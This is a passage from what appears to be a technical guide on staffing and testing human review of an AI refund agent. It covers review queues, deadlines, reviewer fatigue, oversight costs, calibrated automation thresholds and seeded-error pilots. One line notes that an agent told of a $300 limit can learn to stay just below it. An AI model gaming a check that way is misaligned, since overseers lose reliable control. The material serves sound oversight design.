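With three reviewers, A is 15.625 and B is 6.625, so P is about 70%. The mean wait, counting the cases that don't wait at all, is

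W = P/(cμ − λ).

The denominator is the team's spare capacity. Three reviewers can do five more reviews an hour than they receive, so the mean wait is 0.70/5 of an hour, or about 8.4 minutes. A fourth reviewer raises the spare capacity to 15 reviews an hour and lowers P to 32%, which cuts the mean wait to 1.3 minutes.

| Escalation rate | Cases an hour | Mean wait with three reviewers | Mean wait with four reviewers |
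|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 22.5 | 4.5 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| 10% | 25 | 8.4 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 11% | 27.5 | 20 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| 12% | 30 | Grows without limit | 3.1 minutes |
| 15% | 37.5 | Grows without limit | 21 minutes |

With three reviewers, raising the escalation rate from 10% to 11% more than doubles the wait. At 12%, the reviewers are fully loaded and have no spare time to clear the backlog from a busy spell, so the queue grows without limit. Requiring a second approver adds reviews, just as a wider trigger does. If 20 of the 200 daily cases need two reviews, the team has 220 reviews to do and the wait rises to about 20 minutes.

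Dividing the team also makes cases wait longer. Suppose the retailer gives payments, fraud and legal cases one reviewer each, and a third of the escalations go to each queue. The total workload is the same as before, but the mean wait rises to 30 minutes because one reviewer can sit idle while another has six cases waiting. It is better to reserve specialist queues for the cases that need them and let all reviewers share the rest.

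Shortening reviews reduces waits more than one might expect. If better case files cut the average review from six minutes to five, the mean wait with three reviewers would fall to 2.6 minutes. This is an improvement only if reviewers had been spending the saved minute searching for the order record rather than looking at the receipt.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random around a constant average, that review times vary widely (an exponential distribution), and that the queue has had time to settle. If every review took exactly six minutes, the wait would be roughly half as long. Waits will also be shorter than predicted if the queue starts empty each morning, especially near full load. They will be longer when arrivals surge after holidays or when reviewers take breaks. If the three reviewers take hour-long lunches in turn, only two are working for three hours of the day. During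 those hours 75 cases arrive and the reviewers clear 60. The other 15 take about three hours to work off once all three are back.

### Deadlines and the reversibility window

Whether an 8.4-minute wait is too long depends on the *reversibility window*, the time within which someone can still prevent or undo the action. Store credit leaves plenty of time, but a bank transfer may be impossible to undo once sent, so the retailer has to hold it until a person answers.

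Suppose the retailer can cancel a card refund for 30 minutes after sending it. It could then pay at once and review afterwards, so that honest customers don't wait. Besanson compares the window with the mean wait and calls an escalation "structurally too slow" when the wait is longer. Three reviewers pass that test easily, but the mean doesn't show how many cases wait much longer. The chance of waiting longer than a time t is P × e^(−(cμ − λ)t), which is about 6% for half an hour, or 12 cases a day. The review also has to finish within the window. When review time is included, about 11% of cases would miss the window with three reviewers and about 1% with four. The retailer should therefore decide what share of late answers is acceptable and staff accordingly.

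### When nobody answers in time

Under Besanson's rule, the system must refuse an action if no reviewer can answer within the reversibility window. In the paper's worked example, the gate holds an agent's purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds, and the order fails if no procurement manager has ruled by then. Besanson argues that releasing unanswered cases would switch the control off whenever the team is busy, which may be when the company most needs it.

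This is sensible for a €50,000 order, because the buyer can usually place it again an hour later, but it works less well for refunds. With a ten-minute deadline and three reviewers, about 14 cases a day would expire before anyone opened them. That is far fewer than the formula above gives, because each expired case leaves the queue and the others move up. If three-quarters of escalated customers deserve their money, refusing all 14 would wrongly turn away ten or eleven people. Letting the system's own decisions take effect would produce one or two mistakes, because it is wrong on 10% of such cases.

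The default determines whether a fourth reviewer is worth hiring. At $4 for six minutes, a reviewer costs $320 a day, and a fourth would keep about 12 cases from expiring. If the default is to refuse the refund, about nine of those 12 would have been decided wrongly. Preventing those errors is worth $720, so the hire pays for itself. If the default is to release the system's decision, reviewing the 12 cases is worth only about $80, even with the careful team.

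Refusing an action because no reviewer is free can also be dangerous. Suppose the system reads that a kettle "gave my son a nasty jolt" and proposes to suspend sales of that model. Refusing leaves the kettle on sale. Refusal is the fail-safe default Besanson calls it only where doing nothing is safe. Where waiting does harm, the designers should compare the damage from acting wrongly with the damage from not acting, and consider which they could repair. Suspending kettle sales for an afternoon loses a few orders, so suspension should be the default.

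Sometimes a smaller action is better than either extreme. A benefits office that can't review a claim before the weekend could pay one week's benefit provisionally, which limits its loss and lets the claimant buy food. The retailer's defaults could differ by trigger.

| Reason for escalation | If nobody answers in time | Reason for this default |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, small amount | Release the system's decision | It is usually right, and the loss is small |
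| Large refund, or a card that didn't pay for the order | Keep holding, alert the payments manager and tell the customer | The money may be unrecoverable |
| Possible injury | Suspend sales of the product and alert the company lawyer | Delay could hurt someone |
| The customer asked for a person | Keep the case open and alert the head of customer service | The system has already given its answer once |
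| Random quality check | Release the payment and review it later | The check measures errors and needn't delay anyone |

A hold also needs an end date, because otherwise the retailer could effectively refuse a refund without giving a reason. The review software can fail too. In Tallam's architecture, an action proceeds only if every applicable part of the control system confirms that it has done its job, so a crashed queue stops payments. The retailer would want that for large transfers, but it could reasonably let $15 refunds continue.

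Besanson tested the architecture on simulated purchase orders. Such a test can show that software enforces its rules, but not that refusal is the better default for a given business.

### Sending fewer cases when the queue is long

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, take almost the opposite approach to a busy team. In their model, the system should release more decisions without review as the backlog grows. Every case that joins the queue delays the ones behind it, so the true cost of a review is the reviewer's time plus the cost of that extra delay. The system should escalate a case when

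expected loss from releasing it ≥ cost of the review + cost of the added delay.

This rule adds one term to the cost rule for triggers. If reviewers were perfect and each extra case delayed others at a cost of $2, the retailer's threshold would rise from a 5% chance of error to 7.5%. Wang and Rachev prove, under their assumptions, that the threshold should never fall as the queue gets longer.

The second part of the model concerns *drift*, a period in which the AI system makes more errors at the same reported level of risk. A higher error rate is a reason to escalate more, but it also means that more risky cases will arrive, which is a reason to save the reviewers' time for them. To prove that the threshold should fall during drift, Wang and Rachev have to assume that the first effect outweighs the second. They consider this typical of high-stakes work, but a manager couldn't easily check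 it, because the second effect depends on the solution to the whole model.

In one simulation, a content-moderation service received ten items a minute and had five reviewers. One policy used a fixed threshold, another adjusted the threshold to the queue, and a third adjusted it to both the queue and drift.

| Policy | Average total cost | Average items in queue or under review | Severe error rate |
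|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Responds to the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Responds to queue and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Wang and Rachev report a 55% saving over the fixed threshold, which they say builds up massive queues. But their own figures show an average of only 0.22 items in the queue or under review, so the five reviewers were almost always idle. At the stated review speed, they can have seen only about 3% of the items. The fixed threshold was badly chosen, and a lower one that gave the reviewers more work would have made a fairer comparison. Responding to drift as well as the queue cut costs by a further 3.5% but almost halved severe errors, which seems the more useful finding. The paper also gives the team's capacity as 7.5 items a minute, although five reviewers handling 1.2 items a minute each could review only six. Neither rate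 is enough to review everything.

The model includes a limit that managers can use without running the simulation. They can compare the number of cases that a person must see for the system to meet its safety standard, averaged over good periods and bad, with the number the team can review. If the average exceeds the team's capacity, no adjustment of the threshold will help, and the organisation has to hire people or accept fewer requests.

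Passing this test doesn't guarantee timely reviews. Suppose the retailer normally has 15 mandatory cases an hour, but 50 while the system is applying an outdated policy, which happens 10% of the time. The average is 18.5, well below the 30 that three reviewers can handle. Yet one eight-hour day at the higher rate adds 160 cases to the backlog, which take the team more than another full day to clear. The backlog doesn't grow indefinitely, but most of that day's customers wait past any reasonable deadline.

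Wang and Rachev's model and SARC can work together if the retailer separates cases that must be reviewed from those where a review is merely worthwhile. When the queue is busy, the retailer can reasonably release a doubtful $20 refund without review, but not a $900 transfer to an unknown account. Wang and Rachev allow for this by capping how far the threshold can rise. Besanson suggests tightening the trigger as one remedy for an overloaded queue, but a tighter trigger, as the paper uses the term, sends more cases to the queue. It could help only by sending them earlier, while there is still time to answer.

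### Reviewers who tire

In both models, the hundredth review of the day is as good as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated what could happen if later reviews are worse. The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labelled each one by hand as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the system escalated everything above a threshold.

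The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. Turan tried three values of C and looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviews before fatigue starts (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is escalated |
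|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A system that escalates too few actions releases dangerous ones without review, but escalating too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones too. In every run, the best escalation rate was between 64% and 72%, and escalating everything was clearly worse.

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve. For C = 50 and full escalation, the curve alone implies that the reviewer misses about 36% of dangerous actions if they are evenly spread, close to the 39% in the simulation. The formula assumes that reviewers start out perfect and don't recover after a break, so the results are weak evidence about real reviewers. Only measurements on people, which a pilot can provide, would show how fast attention declines.

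The 64–72% range doesn't transfer to other systems either. Turan deliberately chose difficult actions, and 83 of the 125, or 66%, were dangerous by the paper's definition. Since those actions need a person's review, an escalation rate near two-thirds is unsurprising. At the retailer, by contrast, fewer than 3% of the system's decisions are wrong. The labels were also one person's judgement, and when three language-model personas labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately. In other systems too, however, a new trigger can make the existing ones less effective, because its cases use up reviewers' attention that the others needed.

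To address this concern, Reid and colleagues propose that an organisation set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time. It should track the age of the queue, each reviewer's approvals per hour, how long each case stays open, escalation and override rates, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or get more reviewers. Reid and colleagues don't propose a number and haven't tested the control, so each organisation has to find its own limit.

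The limit on reviews per hour should be lower than the fastest pace reviewers can physically manage. At ten reviews an hour, the refund team has no time to stretch or think about an odd case. If the retailer sets the limit at eight, three reviewers can take only 24 of the 25 cases that arrive each hour, so it needs the fourth reviewer regardless of waiting times. The limit should also depend on the risk level, since cases of possible injury are harder to review than small refunds.

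### What the reviewers cost

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable running costs of an AI customer-service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, make up 20–25%. Several later articles repeat the estimate. McKinsey bases the article on its own analysis and client work, and doesn't say how many banks or agents the estimate covers.

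McKinsey's estimate gives oversight's share of variable costs, a qualification that is easy to miss. Oversight takes a smaller share of the total cost because McKinsey counts computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent as fixed costs. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by a software company's technology chief, keeps the qualification. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* quotes the same percentages from a later McKinsey report on financial crime. They still describe customer service there, so they appear to repeat the first estimate rather than come from a second measurement.

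The figure is plausible even without a sample size. The retailer's reviews cost $800 a day, or 40 cents for each of its 2,000 requests. If the model cost 15 cents a request, reviews would make up 73% of the combined cost, even though people see only one request in ten. McKinsey expects a similar review rate, 10–20%, when agents help banks take on new customers.

Oversight's share of variable costs will change with the price and use of models. Bautzer's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* reports that banks' spending on tokens is rising fast and could reach 20% of their total labour costs. If token costs doubled and reviewer costs stayed the same, oversight's share would fall from about 72% to about 59%, even though reviewers did the same amount of work.

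McKinsey advises companies to redesign the work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. The later report in The Tribune says that combining such changes with cheaper models and checking samples instead of every output could cut costs by more than half, though it warns that regulated banks must treat fewer checks as a compliance decision. For the retailer, the cheapest improvement may be to have the agent ask for a missing receipt before it proposes a refund. Besanson similarly suggests that an agent given the rules will propose fewer actions that break them, and argues that halving escalations this way can relieve a saturated queue more than hiring does. The retailer should still monitor refunds of $299, because an agent given the $300 limit can also learn to stay just below it.

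## Setting the automation threshold from pilot data

The retailer can cut the cost of review by reviewing fewer decisions, but it then needs evidence that the decisions it stops checking are good enough. Many AI systems attach a score between 0 and 1 to each output, and the *automation threshold* is the score above which an output goes out without human review. Suppose the retailer decides that at most 5% of released decisions may be wrong. This limit applies to the average of everything released, whereas the cost rule compares a single review with a single likely error. Setting the threshold at 0.95 does not guarantee that the retailer meets the limit, because outputs that score 0.95 may not be correct 95% of the time.

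### Why 0.95 doesn't mean 95% correct

A score is calibrated if outputs that score 0.95 are right 95% of the time. The way models produce scores does not ensure this. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026), one model answered difficult questions about company accounts and a stronger model scored the answers. Of the first attempts that scored 0.95 or more, 12.21% were wrong.

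Models' ratings of their own answers have the same problem. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that answers with higher stated confidence were generally more accurate, but all eight models they tested on questions with images were overconfident on average. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 59.6 for the worst model.

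Some models barely vary their confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, put 41 questions about invented financial documents to six models, three times each. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents to read, it stated a confidence of at least 90 out of 100 for every answer, averaging 98.5, but was right 82.9% of the time. A threshold of 90 would have released all its wrong answers. Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers, so the true gap between confidence and accuracy is probably smaller.

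The retailer can't fix this by subtracting a set amount from every score, because some models err in the other direction. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), models guessed who had written a text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time, while the Claude models were right more often than their stated confidence implied. A newer model doesn't always help either. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues compared 15 models, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, behind models from Google's previous generation. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces part of the inflation to a small group of model components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right.

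A score can therefore rank outputs, but measuring how many outputs above a threshold are wrong requires judged cases. A second model can't easily take over the judging, because it makes mistakes too and people have to label some answers to measure its error rates. Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers, which gave 56 pairings. On text questions, only six pairings needed fewer human labels than having people check a random sample, and on questions with images none did.

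### One rule and a 5% limit

Suppose the retailer commits to a single rule, "release if the score is at least 0.95", before looking at any results. It draws a random sample of the decisions this rule would release and asks an expert to judge each one. It wants a sample large enough that an unsafe rule would rarely pass.

If the true error rate is exactly 5%, each output has a 95% chance of being right, and the chance that n outputs contain no error is 0.95^n. For 58 outputs this is 5.1% and for 59 it is 4.8%. So if 59 outputs contain no error, the retailer can reject an error rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. When the retailer allows up to k errors, the chance of passing is the binomial sum

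P(at most k errors) = Σ C(n, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(n − i), for i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n outputs are wrong. With 93 outputs and one error allowed, the sum is 0.95^93 + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92, or 0.85% + 4.15%, which is just under 5%.

| Errors allowed | Judged outputs needed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
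| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% |
| 6 | 234 | 81% |

The last column is a reason not to run the smallest pilot. If 2% of the retailer's unescalated decisions are wrong, as assumed earlier, the error rate is well within the limit, but the decisions would still fail a 59-decision pilot 70% of the time. They would pass a 234-decision pilot about 80% of the time, and that pilot costs $936 at $4 a judgement.

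The retailer has to choose its row before it starts. If it judges 59 outputs, finds an error, continues to 93, finds another and continues to 124, it gives an unsafe rule three chances to pass. The probability that a rule with a 5% error rate passes at one of those points is about 9%, not 5%.

"95% confidence" means that if a rule's true error rate is 5% or more, it will pass at most one pilot in 20. It doesn't mean that a rule that passes has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how good the rule was likely to be before the pilot.

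A stricter limit needs a larger sample. If no errors are allowed in the sample, its size must be roughly three divided by the limit. To support a 1% limit, the retailer would need 299 outputs without an error.

### Twelve thresholds on the same data

The retailer will want to compare several thresholds and keep the one that releases the most. Suppose it tries 12 on the same judged cases, and all 12 have a true error rate of 5%. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Thresholds that share cases tend to pass or fail together, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

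The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, splits the error allowance equally among the 12 thresholds, giving each 5%/12, or about 0.42%. 0.95^n first falls below that level at n = 107, so the first approval needs 107 outputs without an error, 150 with one error, or 187 with two. Only outputs that the threshold would release count, so judging 107 cases in total isn't enough.

Holm's correction is less strict because the requirement falls as thresholds pass. Once one threshold has passed, the other 11 share the full 5%, so the next needs 106 error-free outputs, and the last needs 59. Starting with fewer candidate thresholds helps more. With three, the first needs only 80 error-free outputs.

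### Cho and Sun's method

Cho and Sun apply this kind of test to systems that get several attempts at a task. A generator model proposes an answer, and a verifier model scores it and comments on it. If the score is below the threshold, the generator revises the answer and the verifier scores it again. A release rule therefore sets a threshold and a maximum number of attempts. Combining thresholds of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 with limits of one to ten attempts gave Cho and Sun 30 candidate rules.

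In the pilot, the organisation randomly assigns each task to one of the three thresholds. The system works on the task until an answer reaches that threshold or the attempts run out. An expert then judges only the first passing answer, since that is the one the system would have released. Tasks with no passing answer need no judgement, but the organisation still records them because it needs them to calculate the share of work the rule can automate. The pilot ends when the experts have made the planned number of judgements.

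One expert judgement can be used to evaluate several rules. If an answer first reaches 0.95 on the third attempt, every rule with that threshold and a limit of three or more attempts would have released it, while those with limits of one or two would have sent the task to a person. The judgement generally can't be used to evaluate rules with a threshold of 1.00, because the system might have continued and released a different answer. Randomly assigning tasks to thresholds gives each threshold its own sample without requiring experts to judge every task three times.

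Each rule now has R judged releases, of which B are wrong. The test's p-value is the probability of B or fewer errors among R releases if the true error rate were 5%, given by the binomial sum above. It is valid however the two models work, provided the pilot tasks are independent.

The correction for multiple candidates is a weighted version of Holm's method. Cho and Sun use a total allowance of 10% (90% confidence), looser than the 95% used so far. Splitting it equally among 30 rules would require 112 error-free outputs for the first approval. But at any threshold, the rule with the most attempts automates the most work, so they reserve a third of the allowance for the three ten-attempt rules. Each of those can pass with 88 error-free outputs, while a rule with fewer attempts needs 118 if it is the first to pass. The procedure ranks the rules by p-value divided by weight and approves them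 in order. After each approval it shares the allowance among the remaining rules, and it stops at the first failure.

Finally, the organisation picks the approved rule that released the largest share of its pilot tasks. If no rule passes, people handle every task. The organisation can use the same data to approve the rules and choose between them because the correction limits the chance that *any* unsafe rule is approved.

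### What the financial study found

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with GPT-5.4 mini as the generator and GPT-6 Luna as the verifier. The generator got 53.6% of answers right at the first attempt and 88.65% by the tenth, so releasing everything would have exceeded the 5% limit even after ten attempts. Cho and Sun set aside 1,000 questions for testing and used the rest to run 30 simulated pilots for each number of judgements.

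On average, the chosen rules released 2.50% of the test questions with 1,000 judgements per pilot and 24.17% with 5,000. In both cases, about 1.20% of the released answers were wrong.

The apparently gradual rise comes from an all-or-nothing choice in each pilot. With 1,000 judgements, three of the 30 pilots approved a rule (a score of 1.00 within ten attempts) and the other 27 sent every question to a person. With 5,000, 29 pilots approved that same rule. The rule released 250 of the 1,000 test questions and got three wrong. More judgements mainly made a pilot more likely to approve this rule, rather than finding a better one. The 1.20% error rate comes from the same three errors each time, though three errors in 250 would comfortably pass the simple test above.

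The experts spent most of their time on the 0.90 and 0.95 thresholds, because far more answers reach those than reach 1.00. The published automation rates imply that only 11–13% of judgements, or about 110–130 out of 1,000, concerned the 1.00 threshold. Approving that threshold requires 88 judgements without an error. An organisation that tested only the 1.00 threshold, at 90% confidence, could have judged 105 answers and allowed two errors. A threshold with a 1.2% error rate would pass that test 87% of the time.

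Nobody knows the right rule in advance, so the retailer could use one batch of judged cases to narrow the candidates to one or two, then test those on a fresh batch.

Cho and Sun prove that the number of human judgements needed also grows with the inverse square of the gap between a rule's true error rate and the limit. They also prove that running the AI more often without human judgements can't remove the need for them. In a simulation with a 10% limit, a rule five percentage points below the limit needed 600 judgements to reach the automation target reliably, and a rule one point below needed 16,300.

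A simpler policy is to release an answer once the verifier has scored it highly several times in a row. Requiring three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 automated 76.9–86.9% of the test questions, but 5.72–8.17% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring consecutive scores of 1.00 produced no errors but automated at most 1.3% of questions. The study included no thresholds between 0.95 and 1.00, so a threshold such as 0.98 might have automated more than a quarter of the work within the limit.

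Cho and Sun checked the grading without a panel of experts. They started from the answers supplied with the questions, corrected the grading software, had the AI tool Codex recheck results against the original reports, and had a researcher settle unclear cases. The review changed the grades of 45,275 of the 84,950 answers from wrong to right and only 190 from right to wrong. If it covered answers marked wrong more thoroughly than those marked right, the published error rates are too low.

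Results were weaker on a subset of 1,676 difficult questions. No rule passed at the 5% limit in any pilot, even with 800 judgements, although the ten-attempt rule at 1.00 appeared to be well within that limit. With a 10% limit, that rule passed in 22 of 30 pilots and released about 29 of 200 test questions without an error. Twenty-nine questions are too few to establish much, since a rule with an error rate of nearly 10% could get them all right by luck one time in 20.

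### Why a higher threshold can mean more errors

Suppose the refund system releases 1,000 decisions at a threshold of 0.90, and 20 of them are wrong. Fifteen of those errors involve forged receipts that look perfect and score 0.99. Raising the threshold to 0.98 cuts the releases to 300 and removes the other five errors, but all 15 forgeries still pass. The error rate rises from 2% to 5%, even though there are fewer errors.

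When the system can revise its answers, raising the threshold can increase even the number of errors. Cho and Sun construct an example with three tasks and three attempts at each, in which only second attempts are ever wrong. At a low threshold, the first task passes on its first attempt, the second on its second and the third on its third, so one released answer is wrong. At a middle threshold, the first task's correct first answer no longer passes but its incorrect second answer does, so two released answers are wrong. At the highest threshold, every task goes to its third attempt and all three answers are right.

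Extra attempts show a similar pattern on the difficult financial questions. At a threshold of 0.90, allowing a second attempt raised the error rate from 13.46% to 14.44%. At 1.00, allowing ten attempts instead of one lowered the rate from 6.25% to 1.48%. The retailer therefore can't test one rule and assume that any stricter rule is at least as safe.

### Conformal risk control and "learn then test"

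Two general methods for setting thresholds differ on this point. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) chooses the loosest threshold at which the average loss in the pilot, plus a small allowance for sample size, stays within the limit. If the loss is 1 for a wrong release and 0 otherwise, the condition is (wrong releases + 1)/(pilot cases + 1) ≤ 5%. A pilot of 59 cases could then include two wrong releases, whereas the exact test allows none. But the guarantee is weaker. It limits the average loss over all the pilots the retailer might have run, so the expected loss at the threshold from any one pilot may exceed the limit, and it counts wrong releases as a share of all cases, not of those released. The method also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any case. Without that condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its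 maximum, so the basic method doesn't suit systems that revise their answers. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) instead treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis and corrects for the number of tests. This generally takes more judged cases, but it limits the chance of approving an unsafe rule and works even when errors rise and fall as the threshold tightens. Cho and Sun's method is of this second type and adds a way to collect the judgements.

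"Learn then test" also offers a correction that needs less data. If the retailer ranks its candidates before seeing the data and stops at the first candidate that fails, it can test each one at the full 5%, so 59 error-free outputs are enough for a candidate to pass. A poor ranking can end the testing before any candidate passes. On the difficult financial questions, the rule that looks safest, which requires a perfect score on the first attempt, released only 32 answers, and two were wrong. A sequence that began with this rule would have stopped there and never reached the ten-attempt rule, which got four wrong out of 270.

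### What the guarantee leaves out

All these methods assume that the cases after launch resemble those in the pilot. If the retailer runs its pilot in October, the sample will contain few unwanted Christmas presents. Similar cases also carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so 59 claims about the same faulty kettle are closer to one observation than to 59.

The models and their instructions also have to stay the same. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, so the retailer should record the exact version it tested and repeat the pilot after a change.

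The tests also assume that the expert is right. If experts miss half of the wrong decisions, a rule with an 8% error rate will appear to have one of 4%, so the reviewers need testing too. Competent experts also sometimes disagree. Cho and Sun removed 377 questions because they couldn't reliably determine the right answer, but the retailer still has to handle claims that its returns policy doesn't clearly settle. It should decide before the pilot how to count disputed cases, and counting them as errors is the cautious choice.

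An error rate counts a wrong $15 refund the same as a $900 payment to a fraudster. The retailer would need 2,995 judged outputs with no severe errors to show at 95% confidence that such errors affect less than 0.1% of released decisions. Few pilots are that large, which is another reason to keep the fixed triggers in force whatever the score. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to limit the average loss in the worst cases rather than across all cases, but a pilot with no severe errors still provides little evidence of how bad they can be.

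A low overall error rate can also hide a group of customers who get much worse decisions. Suppose the system is wrong on 1% of ordinary refunds but on 20% of refunds for goods from outside sellers, which make up 5% of releases. The overall error rate is just under 2%, and the rule would pass the 234-output pilot about four times in five. That pilot would include only about 12 refunds for outside sellers' goods. To release those refunds under the same limit, the retailer would have to sample them separately, check at least 59 and find no errors. It would need a larger sample if it tested several groups.

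## Testing in a pilot whether reviewers catch errors

So far the retailer has only assumed that the careful team catches 90% of the errors it reviews and the hurried team 60%. That difference largely decided whether review made or lost money. A pilot can measure the actual rates if it includes some decisions that the retailer already knows are wrong.

### Four stages

In *shadow running*, the AI system decides live refund requests but its decisions have no effect. Staff handle the same requests in the old way, without seeing its answers, and the retailer compares the two sets of decisions. Staff make mistakes too, so a senior reviewer has to work out which decision was right when the two differ. If they differ on 110 of a day's 2,000 requests, this takes about 11 hours. The senior reviewer should also check a random sample of the requests where they agree, because a good forgery may have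 fooled both the system and the staff. By the end, the retailer knows roughly how often the system is wrong and how many cases the triggers would escalate, and has a collection of real errors to use in later tests.

Shadow running can't show what reviewers will do once they see the system's answer, or how customers will adapt, for instance by splitting a large claim into several small ones. Agents that work in several steps are harder to shadow, because later steps depend on what earlier ones changed. The retailer can move on from shadow running when the triggers fire about as often as it planned, the records are complete and someone has explained every expensive error.

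In the next stage, reviewers check every decision the system makes, and none takes effect until a person approves it. Covering all 2,000 requests would take 25 people, so the retailer might do this for one region with 200 requests a day. This stage shows how long reviews take, how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they reverse. Reviewers will see errors less often than in their eventual job, because the system is wrong on about one request in 36 overall but on one in ten of those it escalates. People who rarely see an error may look less hard for one, so the retailer should also give reviewers some days with only escalated cases. Before the retailer lets any decision take effect without review, the reviewers need to have passed the tests described below, and someone needs to have stopped the system successfully.

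In a limited release, the triggers determine which cases a person sees. The retailer might pick 10% of customers at random so that it can compare them fairly with customers still under the old process. Some of the system's errors reach customers for the first time, so complaints can help reveal them. But rare, severe errors may not appear at all. If the retailer checks all 3,600 unreviewed decisions from 20 working days and finds no severe error, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,200. At full volume, that rate would still mean three severe errors every two days, so the fixed triggers stay in place. The retailer can widen the release if errors among unreviewed decisions stay within its limit and reviewers answer in time.

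During wider release, the retailer raises the share in steps, perhaps to 25%, 50% and 100%. Customers have 14 days to ask for a person, so a step shorter than two weeks would end before many complaints arrive. Each step shows whether the team can cope with more work. The retailer should keep enough staff who know the old process to return to the previous stage if necessary.

### Making seeded errors realistic and harmless

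A *seeded error* is a known wrong output that the retailer places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. AESIA recommends this too, calling it a "forced error". In one of its examples, a system for granting aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right range. AESIA wants organisations to use forced errors before release and in training, but only in test environments, because a deliberate error in a live system could become a real one.

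The drawback of a test environment is that reviewers who know they are in one will probably look harder. A compromise, at least for a system outside the AI Act's high-risk list, is to use seeded cases during the stage in which people review every case. The retailer can give each seeded case an order number that the payment service will never pay, even if the reviewer approves it. An engineer should approve several seeded cases beforehand to confirm that no money moves. The retailer also has to keep the seeded cases out of sales figures and customer records.

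If the planted errors are too obvious, reviewers can catch them without checking carefully. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), an experiment on reading chest X-rays with AI advice, is a useful model. Each participant saw 18 correct recommendations and six wrong ones. The researchers created the wrong ones by reversing the correct recommendation on selected cases, keeping them plausible enough to need checking. They put two in each block of eight cases, shuffled the order, and didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was or where the errors were.

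The retailer can copy most of this, but seeding errors in a quarter of recommendations is too many, since reviewers would soon start to expect them. If it adds six seeded errors a day to 200 escalated cases, the share of wrong decisions rises only from 10% to about 13%. The best seeds are errors from shadow running with the names and dates changed. They should include wrong refusals and wrong payments in roughly their usual proportions, and some should come late in the shift.

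Reviewers should know that the retailer uses seeded errors, though not when. They should also have enough information on the screen to find each one. If a case depends on a record they can't open, it tests the software, and the retailer shouldn't count a miss against them. Seeded cases should count towards reviewers' workload. Individual scores are a poor basis for discipline because each reviewer sees so few seeded errors. A reviewer who catches 82% of errors in the long run will still miss at least two out of five about 22% of the time. It is fairer to report results for the team and use individual misses for coaching. If the retailer treats every miss as misconduct, reviewers will learn to reject anything doubtful, and wrong reversals will rise.

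### Reading the result

Suppose reviewers catch 49 of 60 seeded errors, or 82%. Another 60 would probably give a slightly different figure, so the retailer needs a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share caught, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 49/60, the range is about 70% to 89%. If reviewers also reverse 2% of correct decisions, then reviewing the 200 escalated cases gains the retailer about $30 a day at the bottom of this range and about $340 at the top.

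The retailer might decide that the lower end has to be at least 70%, since review barely pays for itself below that. A team that catches 49 of 60 seeded errors then just passes. But a team whose true detection rate is 82% would catch at least 49 only about six times in ten, so the retailer would often fail a team that is good enough. With 120 seeded errors, the pass mark is 94, and the same team would pass nearly nine times in ten.

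Wrong reversals are easier to measure because each is an override, so a senior reviewer can recheck the day's 20 or so overrides instead of all 200 cases. If reviewers wrongly reverse four of 200 correct decisions, the rate is 2%, but the confidence interval is about 0.8% to 5%. At 5%, review would lose money even if reviewers caught 82% of errors. Six days of escalated cases would supply 1,000 correct decisions, and 20 wrong reversals among them would narrow the interval to between 1.3% and 3.1%.

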